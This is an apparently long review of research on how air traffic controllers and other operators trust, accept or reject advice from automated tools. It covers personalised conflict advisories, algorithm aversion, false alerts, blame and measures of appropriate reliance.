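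The data are too weak to support Westin and colleagues' claim that this replicates the Shannon result. The percentages stand for 14 of 18 advisories and 12 of 18, a difference of two decisions. Even if we treat every decision as independent, which overstates the precision because each trainee made several, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a rise of 40 percentage points to a fall of 18. That range includes the Shannon effect, no effect and a harmful one. To have a good chance of detecting an effect the size of Shannon's, the researchers would have needed roughly 100 advisories of each kind.

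The follow-up therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the Shannon result. Inconsistency is the best-supported of the three explanations for the rejected replays, but the researchers did not show that it caused the rejections. They also say they may have defined a match wrongly. A controller may care which aircraft passes in front but not which one turns, so an advisory that copies the turn could miss what mattered to the controller.

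### How a tool learns a style

A working tool cannot replay old solutions, because live traffic seldom repeats itself exactly, so it has to predict what the controller would do in a new situation. Asking the controller is an unreliable way to find out. In the Swedish simulations, seven people consistently solved the conflict by taking aircraft A behind aircraft B. When the researchers asked the group afterwards how they would solve it, nobody proposed that, and four proposed taking B behind A.

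Engineers have therefore turned to learning from recorded decisions. Each example consists of a traffic situation, described by positions, speeds and the angle between the paths, and a label recording what the controller did. In behaviour cloning, the software learns to predict the label from the situation. If sᵢ is the i-th situation, aᵢ the controller's action and f the model, training adjusts f to make the average error as small as possible:

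(1/n) × Σ L(f(sᵢ), aᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples and L measures how far the predicted action is from the real one. The objective function now measures how closely the predicted actions match the controller's, so distance flown and fuel burned matter only as far as they influenced the controller's choices.

Guleria, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Towards conformal automation in air traffic control*, apply behaviour cloning to conflict resolution. In *Conformal automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks*, van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues generate personal advisories with a type of network best known for recognising images. An earlier project, *Building Strategic Conformal Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Machine Learning*, found that software could identify operators' strategies from demonstrations and learn to apply similar ones.

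Inconsistent operators limit how well any of these models can do. If a controller facing the same situation turns the aircraft left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time, a model that always predicts left will be wrong 30% of the time, and more data on that situation won't help. Averaging can make matters worse. Suppose the controller turns the aircraft 30 degrees left half the time and 30 degrees right the other half. A model trained to minimise the squared error in the heading will predict the average, which is straight ahead, into the conflict that both of the controller's turns avoid.

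One way round this is to predict the decision in stages, first the direction and then the size of the turn. Guleria, Tran and colleagues (2021) used chains of models, in which one prediction can feed into the next, to produce a complete resolution for the aircraft being moved. Staged prediction also fits the Swedish and Irish recordings, in which controllers were more consistent in their broad choices than in the details. The tool could follow the controller's preference for passing behind or in front, and calculate the exact heading itself.

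Another difficulty is getting enough data. Westin had four solutions per controller for each conflict and would have liked about twenty. Pooling controllers provides more examples, but the group average may not describe anyone in the group. If half prefer to pass in front and half behind, the pooled data are no easier to learn from than one inconsistent controller's. A compromise is to group similar solutions, so that a tool can learn a few common styles and match each controller to the closest one.

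A learned style may also apply only to the equipment on which the controller demonstrated it. The Swedish trainees tended to use speed changes more often with the fuller display. The researchers had built the matching advisories from solutions made with the simpler ring, so some advisories may no longer have matched what the trainees wanted to do. Upgrading the screen could therefore mean collecting the data again.

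Controllers may reject a tool's advice even when the tool accurately predicts their choices, as the rejected replays show. Westin, Borst and colleagues later tested a personalised tool with working controllers in the MAHALO trial.

### The price of matching

The most obvious objection to a tool that copies its operator is that it also copies the operator's mistakes. *An Investigation into the Use of Novel Conflict Detection and Resolution Automation* (Borst, Westin and Hilburn, 2012) reports an early MUFASA trial in which three retired controllers and two students used the coloured ring. The controllers lost separation in half of the scenarios, while the students never did. The controllers were sceptical of the display and appeared to rely on their own judgement. They also had a lower-resolution screen, and five people are too few to prove much, but a tool trained on those controllers would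 have learned some poor solutions.

Proponents reply that a tool can learn selectively. Engineers can remove unsafe examples and keep the methods that controllers agree are good, as the CORA project intended. A model of an expert can outperform the expert because it applies the same rule every time and does not get tired or distracted. But it cannot use anything outside its data, so it lacks the local knowledge that makes some overrides worthwhile.

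Westin acknowledges that matching can raise acceptance whether or not the advice is good, and filtering does not remove this risk. A controller has some reason to feel more confident when a colleague independently suggests the same turn, but agreement from a tool trained on the controller's own past decisions is much weaker evidence, because the tool reproduces the controller's habits and blind spots. The MUFASA experiments show that controllers accept more matching advice, but they could not test whether controllers still catch matching advice that is wrong, because every advisory was safe.

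Critics also ask what is gained by telling controllers to do what they would have done anyway. Accepting a ready-made solution may be quicker than working one out, but a tool that only reproduces the controller's usual route saves no distance. A matched tool that does shorten the route has to balance more frequent acceptance against smaller savings. Suppose controllers accept an optimiser's advisories 56.6% of the time, as they did their colleagues' solutions, and matched advisories 75% of the time, and that a rejected advisory saves nothing. If the optimiser saves 2 miles per accepted advisory, it averages 1.13 miles across all advisories. To do as well, the matched tool has to save at least 1.51 miles per accepted advisory, about three-quarters of what the optimiser saves.

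Matching the controller's style sacrifices least where several solutions are about equally good. In a symmetrical right-angle conflict, turning either aircraft behind the other adds the same distance, so the tool can follow the controller's preference without losing efficiency. More generally, it could find all the solutions within, say, half a mile of the optimum and recommend the one closest to the controller's style. Westin, too, expects matching to be most useful where there is no agreed standard for the best solution. Where one solution is clearly best and the controller habitually misses it, a useful tool should recommend that solution even though it doesn't match the controller's style.

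The third objection is that a tool reinforcing personal habits could make it harder for controllers to work together. Many work in pairs, with one handling the aircraft and the other planning ahead, and every controller hands over to someone else at the end of a shift. Each has to understand what the other is doing and why, which is easier when they follow standard procedures. Such a tool also complicates handover, because the relieving controller inherits half-finished solutions in a colleague's style while the tool starts recommending solutions in the relieving controller's own.

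Proponents accept much of this. Westin suggests that matching may help most while a tool is new and operators are deciding whether to use it, and that trainees, who have not yet settled on a method, may benefit less. A control centre could also limit personalisation to choices that its procedures leave open.

The tool could also leave out the recommendation and show every controller the same picture of which headings and speeds are safe. Each could then solve the conflict in their own way, and the tool would not need to learn anyone's style. Westin thinks this may often be the better approach, but the controller still has to choose a solution, which becomes harder as traffic grows and there is less time for each aircraft.

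## Errors, responsibility and the preference for human judgement

Operators may also reject a recommendation simply because it comes from a machine, even when it is sound and they have no better idea. The term "algorithm aversion" comes from forecasting experiments, where researchers can check afterwards which forecast was right.

### Giving up on an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people. In the first, 361 young adults in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well each had later done compared with classmates, as a percentile. A statistical model used the same facts to make its own predictions. Participants then chose whether their predictions or the model's would determine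 their pay for ten more applicants, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

Before participants chose whether to bet on the model's predictions or their own, a quarter of them saw the model's predictions for 15 applicants alongside the true results. Another quarter made their own predictions and saw how those turned out, another quarter did both, and the rest did neither. The model was wrong by 22 percentiles on average and the participants by 27. Betting on the model would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on themselves. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not.

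Across the five experiments, 82% of the people who saw both the model's and the human forecaster's results (610 of 741) saw the model do better, yet this group was still among the least likely to choose it. Their choice is harder to justify than that of people who saw only the model's mistakes, who might reasonably hope to do better. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.63 among those who had seen both. Confidence in their own predictions was almost the same in the two groups, at 2.70 and 2.66.

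People expected far too much, which was part of the problem. In another task, they ranked the 50 US states by number of airline passengers. Those who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 states exactly right and themselves to rank about 17. The model actually got 6, and they would have got 2. Both were bound to fall short, but people held this mainly against the model. They also thought humans were better at learning from mistakes, which may make a model's error look like a permanent defect.

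The aversion seems to have been weaker in the airline task, where human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. The correlation between seeing both sets of results and betting on the human, a rough measure of the effect, works out at about 0.38 in the first experiment and 0.15 in the larger of the two airline experiments, although the second group were online volunteers and may have differed in other ways. A large enough advantage for the model might remove the effect altogether, but Dietvorst and colleagues did not find out how large.

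### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference among lay people, who gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Participants made an estimate, received advice, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers measured the weight given to advice by how far each person moved towards it. Someone who first guesses 100, hears 140 and settles on 120 has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5. The preference held for estimates from a photograph and for forecasts of song popularity and romantic attraction.

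The two sets of results conflict less than their names suggest. Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes, and most of Dietvorst's participants who had seen no forecasts beforehand also chose the model. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement instead of another person's. Likewise, across Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves.

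Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, and that this made them less accurate. The professionals made little use of advice from other people either, so they may simply have been very sure of themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about the subject also used a helpful formula less and did worse.

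A more recent meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* by Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025), pooled 163 studies. People tended to prefer AI when they both thought it more capable than a human and saw no need to treat the case individually. Otherwise, they tended to prefer a human. A controller could therefore think a tool calculates better than any person and still want to handle a particular conflict personally because the traffic that day was unusual.

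### A small say in the result

People become much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its output a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. They told everyone that a model was available and was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants chose between their own forecasts and the model's, and the researchers varied whether and how participants who chose the model could change its forecasts.

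| Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Laboratory experiment (288 people) | Online experiment (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% chose the model | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |
| Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles on each | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles on each | not tested | 68% |

Allowing people to change the model's forecasts by up to two percentiles raised use of the model almost as much as allowing ten, even though two percentiles is small compared with an average error of 17.5. People allowed two percentiles moved the forecasts by only 1.33 on average. Their accuracy improved because more of them used the model. In a third experiment, people who had worked with an adjustable model were more satisfied with the process than those who could not change its forecasts, and more likely to choose an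 algorithm for their next forecasts.

Air traffic control tools often allow similar adjustments, such as changing an advised heading by five degrees. But a small turn can do a lot of damage, unlike a small adjustment to a forecast. In the earlier example of two converging aircraft, a two-degree change reduced separation by more than the margin some optimal advisories leave. A tool that allows adjustments therefore has to check the clearance again after each one, before the controller sends it.

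Pilots also seem to want people involved. In *Pilot Confidence with ATC Automation using Cockpit Situation Display Tools*, Ligda, Johnson and colleagues showed twelve qualified airline pilots 384 computed solutions to conflicts in a NASA simulation. Eleven were comfortable with a system in which a controller reviewed each solution and the pilot then checked it on a traffic display, but only two were comfortable if no controller reviewed it and the pilot saw only the new route.

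The pilots rated 115 of the solutions (30%) as marginal or worse, although the software's predictions in this simulation were free of error. About half of the reasons the researchers could classify for these ratings concerned efficiency, and another fifth concerned safety. These complaints are about the manoeuvres, and the pilots might have made them to a human adviser who proposed the same ones.

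### From forecasters to licensed operators

The forecasting experiments isolate aversion well because the participants had no relevant training and no more information than the model, so they were unlikely to have a good reason to overrule it. Controllers and grid operators often have knowledge that the software lacks. Their refusals mix aversion with sound objections, and the forecasting results cannot be used to estimate how much of each is involved.

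Dietvorst's participants also had to commit to one forecaster before seeing the predictions that would count, whereas an operator can usually inspect each advisory before accepting or rejecting it. Participants learned the right answer after every practice forecast, but a controller who rejects an advisory seldom finds out how it would have worked. Controllers may therefore remember an obvious blunder, such as an altitude for the wrong direction of flight, but not a rejected advisory that would have worked.

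Other differences suggest that aversion could be stronger in a control room. Operators are experts, their own judgement is the alternative, and they see the tool's mistakes shift after shift. In the experiments, all three were associated with lower use of algorithms. The little direct evidence suggests otherwise. The five experienced Swedish controllers described earlier accepted nearly every advisory, whether it was labelled as coming from a human or a machine. But that simulation contained no bad advice, so the controllers never saw the kind of mistakes that put Dietvorst's participants off.

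### Why most alerts can be false

In live operations, the software errors controllers see most often are warnings of conflicts that never happen. Even an accurate system will give these false warnings frequently, because real conflicts are rare. Suppose software checks 10,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 10 would lose separation if nobody intervened. It detects 99% of the real conflicts and wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs. On average it will produce 9.9 correct alerts and 99.9 false ones, so only 9% of its alerts will be right.

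In general, if p is the proportion of pairs in real conflict, h the proportion of real conflicts that the software detects, and f the proportion of safe pairs that it wrongly flags, then

chance that an alert is right = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Engineers can make the software less sensitive, but it then misses more real conflicts. Suppose a stricter setting flags only 0.1% of safe pairs but detects 90% of real conflicts. The software now gives 9 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, so nearly half are correct, but it misses one real conflict in ten instead of one in a hundred. Since a missed conflict can kill people and a false alert usually wastes a few seconds, designers have good reason to accept many false alerts.

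Controllers may stop responding to safety alerts altogether. The FAA commissioned a study of this risk after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) compared radar data and voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts from 22 facilities. These alerts do not recommend a solution. Controllers made no recorded response to 62% of the alerts in en-route airspace and 44% of those nearer airports.

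None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller's failure to keep aircraft properly separated. When controllers responded to a conflict, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time. About a third of the alerts were so brief that the controller must already have solved the problem, or it had resolved itself. Recordings also don't show when a controller looks at the aircraft and correctly decides to do nothing. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81–87% of conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information.

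Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a "cry-wolf" effect, in which false alerts make controllers complacent about true ones. They examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. They found no sign that controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts responded more slowly to true alerts or missed more of them. With only five facilities to compare, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

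The two estimates differ partly because an alert can be useless without being false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) distinguishes alerts with no justification from nuisance alerts, which are correct by the software's rules but persist because the software has no information that the controller has already dealt with the problem. False alerts can also be far more common than in the American data. In the West African upper airspace that Diack and colleagues studied, 313 of 315 conflict alerts were false.

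*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports a cry-wolf effect in the laboratory. Student pilots did a task resembling flying while a display warned them about nearby traffic. As false alerts became more common, the students complied with alerts less often and did better at the flying task, presumably because they paid less attention to the warnings. Working controllers may be less vulnerable because they are already watching the traffic and have often acted before the alert sounds, though this protects them least when they are too busy to keep up.

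The collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025 happened in such conditions. An army helicopter struck an airliner that was about to land, killing 67 people. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) analysis that its chairwoman sent to Congress, states that one controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, with 12 aircraft on frequency in the final 90 seconds. A conflict alert sounded about 20 seconds before the collision.

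Less than two seconds after the alert, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner, and three seconds later he told them to pass behind it. He recalled spotting the conflict during his own scan, so the alert may not have prompted the question. The crew missed part of the instruction because someone in the helicopter had keyed a microphone. They replied that they had the airliner in sight and would stay clear of it, and the controller accepted this, as he had earlier in the flight. Homendy attributes the controller's confidence partly to the many times this arrangement had worked.

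Conflict alerts were common at the airport. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wilson (2026) calls desensitisation a concern but does not find that it contributed to the collision. The alert also looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was. More than 17 years before the collision, Allendoerfer and colleagues had recommended alerts that become more conspicuous with urgency. Grading the alerts would help controllers tell which to deal with first, though it would not reduce the number of false alarms.

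### Who answers for the outcome

Operators also have to answer for what happens after they follow or reject advice, which can make them refuse an advisory they believe is probably better. If a controller uses a standard method and it goes wrong, colleagues and investigators will recognise the method, but if the controller followed a strange-looking advisory, someone is likely to ask why a professional did not see the problem.

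Suppose a standard solution leads to a serious error twice in 10,000 uses and an unusual advisory does so once. If the controller expects three times as much blame for an error made with the advisory, the expected blame per 10,000 uses is 3 units with the advisory and 2 with the standard solution. A controller who wanted to avoid blame would refuse the advisory and double the risk to passengers. Such a controller would accept the advisory only if it were more than three times as safe as the standard solution. The controller need not dislike machines to make this choice, and so might happily follow the same advisory in a simulator.

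There is some evidence of unequal blame in other professions. Dietvorst and colleagues cite Shaffer and colleagues (2013), who found that people judged doctors more harshly for consulting a computer than for consulting another person. There is much less evidence from air traffic control. Accident investigations show what others expect of a controller, but the Washington controller had no recommended solution to follow or refuse, so the case cannot show how investigators would have treated an error made on a computer's advice.

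The NTSB's investigation of the midair collision near Washington, D.C. shows that investigators can fault a controller's actions while placing most of the blame elsewhere. Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C.* (2026) reports that investigators said the controller should have issued a safety alert, an explicit warning to the pilots. They also found that controllers at the tower had repeatedly told the FAA that helicopters were passing too close to aircraft approaching the runway involved, and that the FAA had not acted. In AVweb's *NTSB DCA midair collision was preventable*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy calls human error "a consequence, not a cause". Controllers who expect investigators to take this view may worry less about being blamed for an unusual decision, but they still have to explain it.

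Responsibility can also push operators towards accepting bad advice. If an employer treats following the advisory as standard practice, a controller who rejects it and then has an accident will have to explain why. Current rules, however, mostly leave the judgement with the controller. The FAA rule that Allendoerfer and colleagues quote tells controllers to "evaluate the reason for the alert without delay and take appropriate action", which obliges them to consider a conflict alert but not to move an aircraft. British controllers learn never to rely on tools alone. Under rules like these, saying that the computer recommended an action is a weak defence, so refusing an unfamiliar advisory is often safer for the controller's career.

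A more accurate algorithm would do little to change that. A control centre that wants its staff to use unusual advisories would have to decide in advance what checks controllers should make when accepting one, and support those who made the checks if the advisory turns out badly.

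## How trust in a tool is formed, measured and corrected

When controllers decide how closely to check an advisory, they are also judging the tool that produced it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) brings together research on these judgements from psychology, sociology and engineering. It defines trust as an attitude, separate from the act of relying on a tool, and many later researchers have adopted this definition.

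In their account, beliefs about a tool lead to trust, trust leads to an intention to rely on the tool, and that intention leads to action unless something, such as a lack of time, prevents it.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information people base their trust on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the tool does and how well it has done it. Process is how the tool works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is what the designers built it for.

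If a conflict-resolution tool has recommended good turns for months, the controller has evidence about its performance. A controller who also knows that the software assumes a standard rate of climb can expect trouble with a heavily loaded aircraft before any advisory has gone wrong. If the designers built the tool mainly to save fuel, the controller has reason to check its safety margins more closely.

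An operator who knows only a tool's track record cannot tell from a failure how the tool will perform in other situations. Research on relationships between people suggests that trust is fragile when it has only one basis. Lee and See think this helps explain why trust in automation sometimes survives failures and sometimes collapses.

They doubt that operators work all this out by calculation. Reputation matters. In one experiment they cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but a rumour that understated how common false alarms were counteracted the effect. Feelings matter too. After computers took over the readings, a boiler operator who used to judge the fire by its colour and sound told the researcher Shoshana Zuboff, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells."

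Trust can fail to match a tool's abilities in several ways. Poor calibration means the overall level of trust is too high or too low. Poor resolution means trust hardly changes when the tool's ability changes a lot. Poor specificity means the operator trusts everything the tool does equally, or doesn't adjust that trust when conditions change.

Specificity matters a good deal in air traffic control. Suppose a tool is right in 99% of conflicts between level aircraft, which make up three-quarters of all conflicts, and in 80% of the rest, which involve a climb. It is right about 94% of the time overall. A controller who trusts it at that level in every conflict is well calibrated on average, but will check too much when both aircraft are level and too little when one is climbing. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes a framework in which the main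 problem is that operators fail to understand the conditions in which a tool does well or badly.

### Trust as a running count

Researchers have mostly measured trust with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment, which misses how it rose and fell along the way. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, model the changes with a beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1. Two numbers, a and b, determine its shape, and the predicted level of trust is its mean:

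trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. These amounts and the starting values of a and b differ from person to person. For example, a controller might start with a = 2 and b = 2, with each success adding 1 to a and each failure adding 3 to b.

| Event | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Nine successes | 11 | 2 | 0.85 |
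| One failure | 11 | 5 | 0.69 |
| Seventeen more successes | 28 | 5 | 0.85 |

The tool needs 17 successes to regain the trust lost through one failure. If the failure had come after 90 successes instead of nine, trust would have fallen only from 0.98 to 0.95, because one failure counts for less against a longer record. The starting values represent what the controller believed beforehand and how firmly. A controller who started at 20 and 20 would also begin with a trust of 0.50, but nine successes would raise it only to 0.59.

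Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones and looked for threats in the drones' images, with help from an automatic detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model used a person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that to predict the rest, with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. For most people, failures affected trust more than successes did.

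The model did not fit every participant. Four reported almost no trust throughout, and some others' trust rose and fell in ways the model could not predict. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) likewise found that trust after 40 trials depended on people's general disposition to trust as well as on the tool's reliability.

If a tool's reliability r stays constant, trust in the model eventually settles. With weights of 1 and 3, it settles at

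r / (r + 3(1 − r))

For a tool that is right 95% of the time, this trust rating is 0.86. The rating need not match the tool's accuracy, because it is not an estimate of probability, and people who have more to lose from a failure may reasonably be warier. To estimate reliability, the controller would need to give successes and failures equal weight.

Guo and Yang assume that the tool's ability never changes, which is a serious limitation for software that engineers keep updating. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time. After 100 advisories, a is 82, b is 62 and trust is 0.57. An update then removes the fault that caused all its failures. Under the model, the tool would need 270 successes in a row to raise trust to 0.85. A controller who understood the fault could discard the old failures at once, which is a good reason to tell operators how a tool works as well as how often it has been right.

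The model also assumes that people learn the result of each task immediately. Controllers who refuse an advisory usually don't learn whether it would have worked. Suppose the nine successes in the table came during training, and the controller uses the tool on live traffic only while trust is at least 0.70. The failure lowers trust to 0.69, the controller stops using the tool, and the 17 successes that would have restored trust never happen. Over-reliance can also sustain itself, because a poor advisory looks like a success if the controller accepts it and the aircraft happen to pass safely.

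### How British controllers judge their tools

Working controllers seem to keep something like several running estimates of a tool's reliability, rather than one. In their 2025 study of British operations rooms, Procter and Rouncefield use the term "trust contours" for the areas of higher and lower trust that controllers recognise within a single tool. For example, one controller who thought a tool was right about 90% of the time said of the remaining cases, "Just watch this and not fully trust it."

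The beta model can represent this if it keeps separate counts. Suppose six of the nine early successes involved level aircraft and three involved a climb, and each pair of counts started at 2 successes and 2 failures. Trust in the tool is then 0.80 for level aircraft and 0.71 for climbs. A failure on a climb cuts trust for climbs to 0.50, while trust for level aircraft stays at 0.80. However, each count grows more slowly, so the controller needs longer to learn what the tool can do.

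Controllers shorten that process by pooling experience. They work in watches, groups of staff who follow the same shift pattern. One controller told the researchers that colleagues are good at sharing tips and discussing why someone used a tool in a certain way, so a controller can learn about a tool's weakness without encountering it themselves. Watches also differ in how they use the same equipment, so what controllers learn may depend on which watch they join.

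Procter and Rouncefield (2026) found that controllers also draw on their understanding of how a tool works. Controllers' habit of checking one tool against another is most useful when the tools have different sources of information. Two tools that use the same out-of-date flight plan will give the same wrong answer.

Controllers adjust their trust in colleagues in much the same way. When they work with an experienced colleague whose style they know, they rely more on unspoken agreements about how to hand over an aircraft, and take shortcuts that get traffic through faster and save fuel. They state their intentions explicitly and control more cautiously if the colleague is unfamiliar or newly qualified. Training and licensing give them a minimum level of trust in any colleague, which then changes with experience on the watch.

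These studies are good evidence of how controllers judge a tool, but much weaker evidence that their judgements are accurate, because Procter and Rouncefield did not compare controllers' beliefs with records of the tools' performance. They did not check whether the tool said to be "90%" right was right that often, or whether the cases that made the controller cautious were the ones where it failed.

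### One acceptance rate, two results

Such a check would have to cover which advisories the operator accepts as well as how many. Suppose a tool issues 100 advisories, of which 95 are right. Two operators each reject 20, and each finds a correct solution of their own in 18 of those 20 cases. The first operator rejects four of the five bad advisories, while the second rejects only one of them.

| | First operator | Second operator |
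|---|---|---|
| Right advisories accepted | 79 | 76 |
| Wrong advisories accepted | 1 | 4 |
| Right advisories rejected | 16 | 19 |
| Wrong advisories rejected | 4 | 1 |
| Correct solutions after rejecting | 18 | 18 |
| Correct results in total | 97 | 94 |

Both operators accept 80% of the advisories, but the first does better than the tool would have done alone, and the second does worse. The second operator accepts 80% of the right advisories (76 of 95) and 80% of the wrong ones (4 of 5), as we would expect from someone who rejected one in five at random.

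In general, if the operator rejects R advisories, k of them bad, and solves a proportion q of the rejected cases correctly, the number of correct results changes by

k − (1 − q)R

Here (1 − q)R is 2, so an operator has to catch at least three of the five bad advisories to improve on the tool. If the tool were right 99 times out of 100, an operator who still rejected 20 advisories could not improve on it, even by catching the only bad one.

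*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same problem for decisions with two possible answers, such as granting or refusing a loan. If a tool is right in 70% of cases and people accept 70% of its recommendations, the final decisions can be from 40% to 100% correct, depending on which recommendations they reject.

The formulas assume there are only two possible answers, so they don't transfer directly to air traffic control. With two answers, rejecting the right one means choosing the wrong one. If a tool gets 95 of 100 answers right and its user rejects 20, at least 15 of the final answers will be wrong. But a controller who rejects a good turn can choose a good climb instead, so a needless rejection may only waste some time or fuel.

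### Published measures of appropriate reliance

The simplest measures count how often people agree with the system, whether or not its advice is right. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all decisions that match the system's advice, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the system's answer.

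Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people make a decision, see the advice and then decide again. They propose two measures:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which they switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which they kept their own answer.

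Both measures would be 100% for someone who always knew when to follow the advice. They leave out cases in which the person and the machine agreed from the start, because the final answer then doesn't show whether the person relied on the advice.

Schemmer and colleagues tried this with people recruited online, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Among those given advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. The researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

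People switched to the advice in 30% of cases when it was right and they were wrong, and in 28% when it was wrong and they were right. They mostly kept their own answers whether or not the advice was correct, and their accuracy went from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it. Researchers need to report both how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice, because a high score on the first can simply mean that someone is compliant, and a high score on the second that someone is stubborn.

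Schoeffer and colleagues offer a single score for the accuracy of a person's final decisions, where 0 is the worst accuracy possible at that person's acceptance rate and 1 is the best. Comparing scores between people with different acceptance rates can be misleading. With a tool that is right 70% of the time, a person who cannot tell good advice from bad scores about 0.7 if they accept 30% of it, 0.5 if they accept half and 0.3 if they accept 70%.

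There is still no standard measure of reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten used Schemmer's approach, ten used an older one based only on the final decision, and two measured whether the advice had moved people towards better or worse decisions. If a person is wrong, receives wrong advice and stays wrong, the older approach counts this as over-reliance, while Schemmer's leaves it out. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices.

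Questionnaires are a poor substitute for these measures. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

The measures would be hard to apply in a control room. Controllers don't usually record a decision before an advisory appears, and making them do so would take time and might commit them to their first idea. Somebody also has to decide which advisories were right. Even then, there may be too few bad advisories to show whether operators differ in skill. In the example, one operator caught four of five and the other caught one of five, but if they were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

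### When operators accept too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead an operator to follow a bad advisory, or to overlook a problem because no alarm has sounded. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene.

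Accidents like this show that professional crews can over-rely on automation. They don't show how often this happens, because investigators don't see the voyages on which someone noticed the error in time. Lee and See also cite an experiment in which pilots relied on automation more than students did. This suggests that experience with automation can increase reliance, though greater reliance is a fault only when the automation is wrong.

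The evidence from controllers is even more limited. Two of the five experienced Swedish controllers described earlier said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with, but every advisory in that simulation was safe.

Experiments with other kinds of participants find a lot of over-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people who received wrong advice without an explanation corrected it only 40% of the time. Dunning and colleagues (2024), cited by Schoeffer and colleagues, found that people tended to rely too much on a highly capable AI system and too little on a less capable one.

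Relying heavily on a very good tool may be a sensible use of time. Suppose a careful check takes five seconds. If one advisory in 20 is wrong, finding each error takes 100 seconds of checking. If one in 1,000 is wrong, it takes 83 minutes. Raees and Papangelis note that people weigh the effort of checking against what is at stake, and over-rely less when a right answer is worth more. In air traffic control, catching a serious error may be worth 83 minutes of checking. But the controller has to do that checking five seconds at a time, often in heavy traffic, and nearly every check will find nothing wrong.

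A questionnaire may not help a control centre identify the people most likely to miss an automation failure. In one study cited by Lee and See, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while those who scored low detected 19%. Lee and See suggest that more trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, though they say this needs further research.

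### People with AI against the better of the two

Both kinds of error reduce what an operator and a tool achieve together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

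*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of this work, finds the same pattern in newer studies. Across 1,955 results, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. Only 171 results also included the AI's performance alone, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Results varied enormously between studies, so neither average is a good predictor of how a particular tool will perform.

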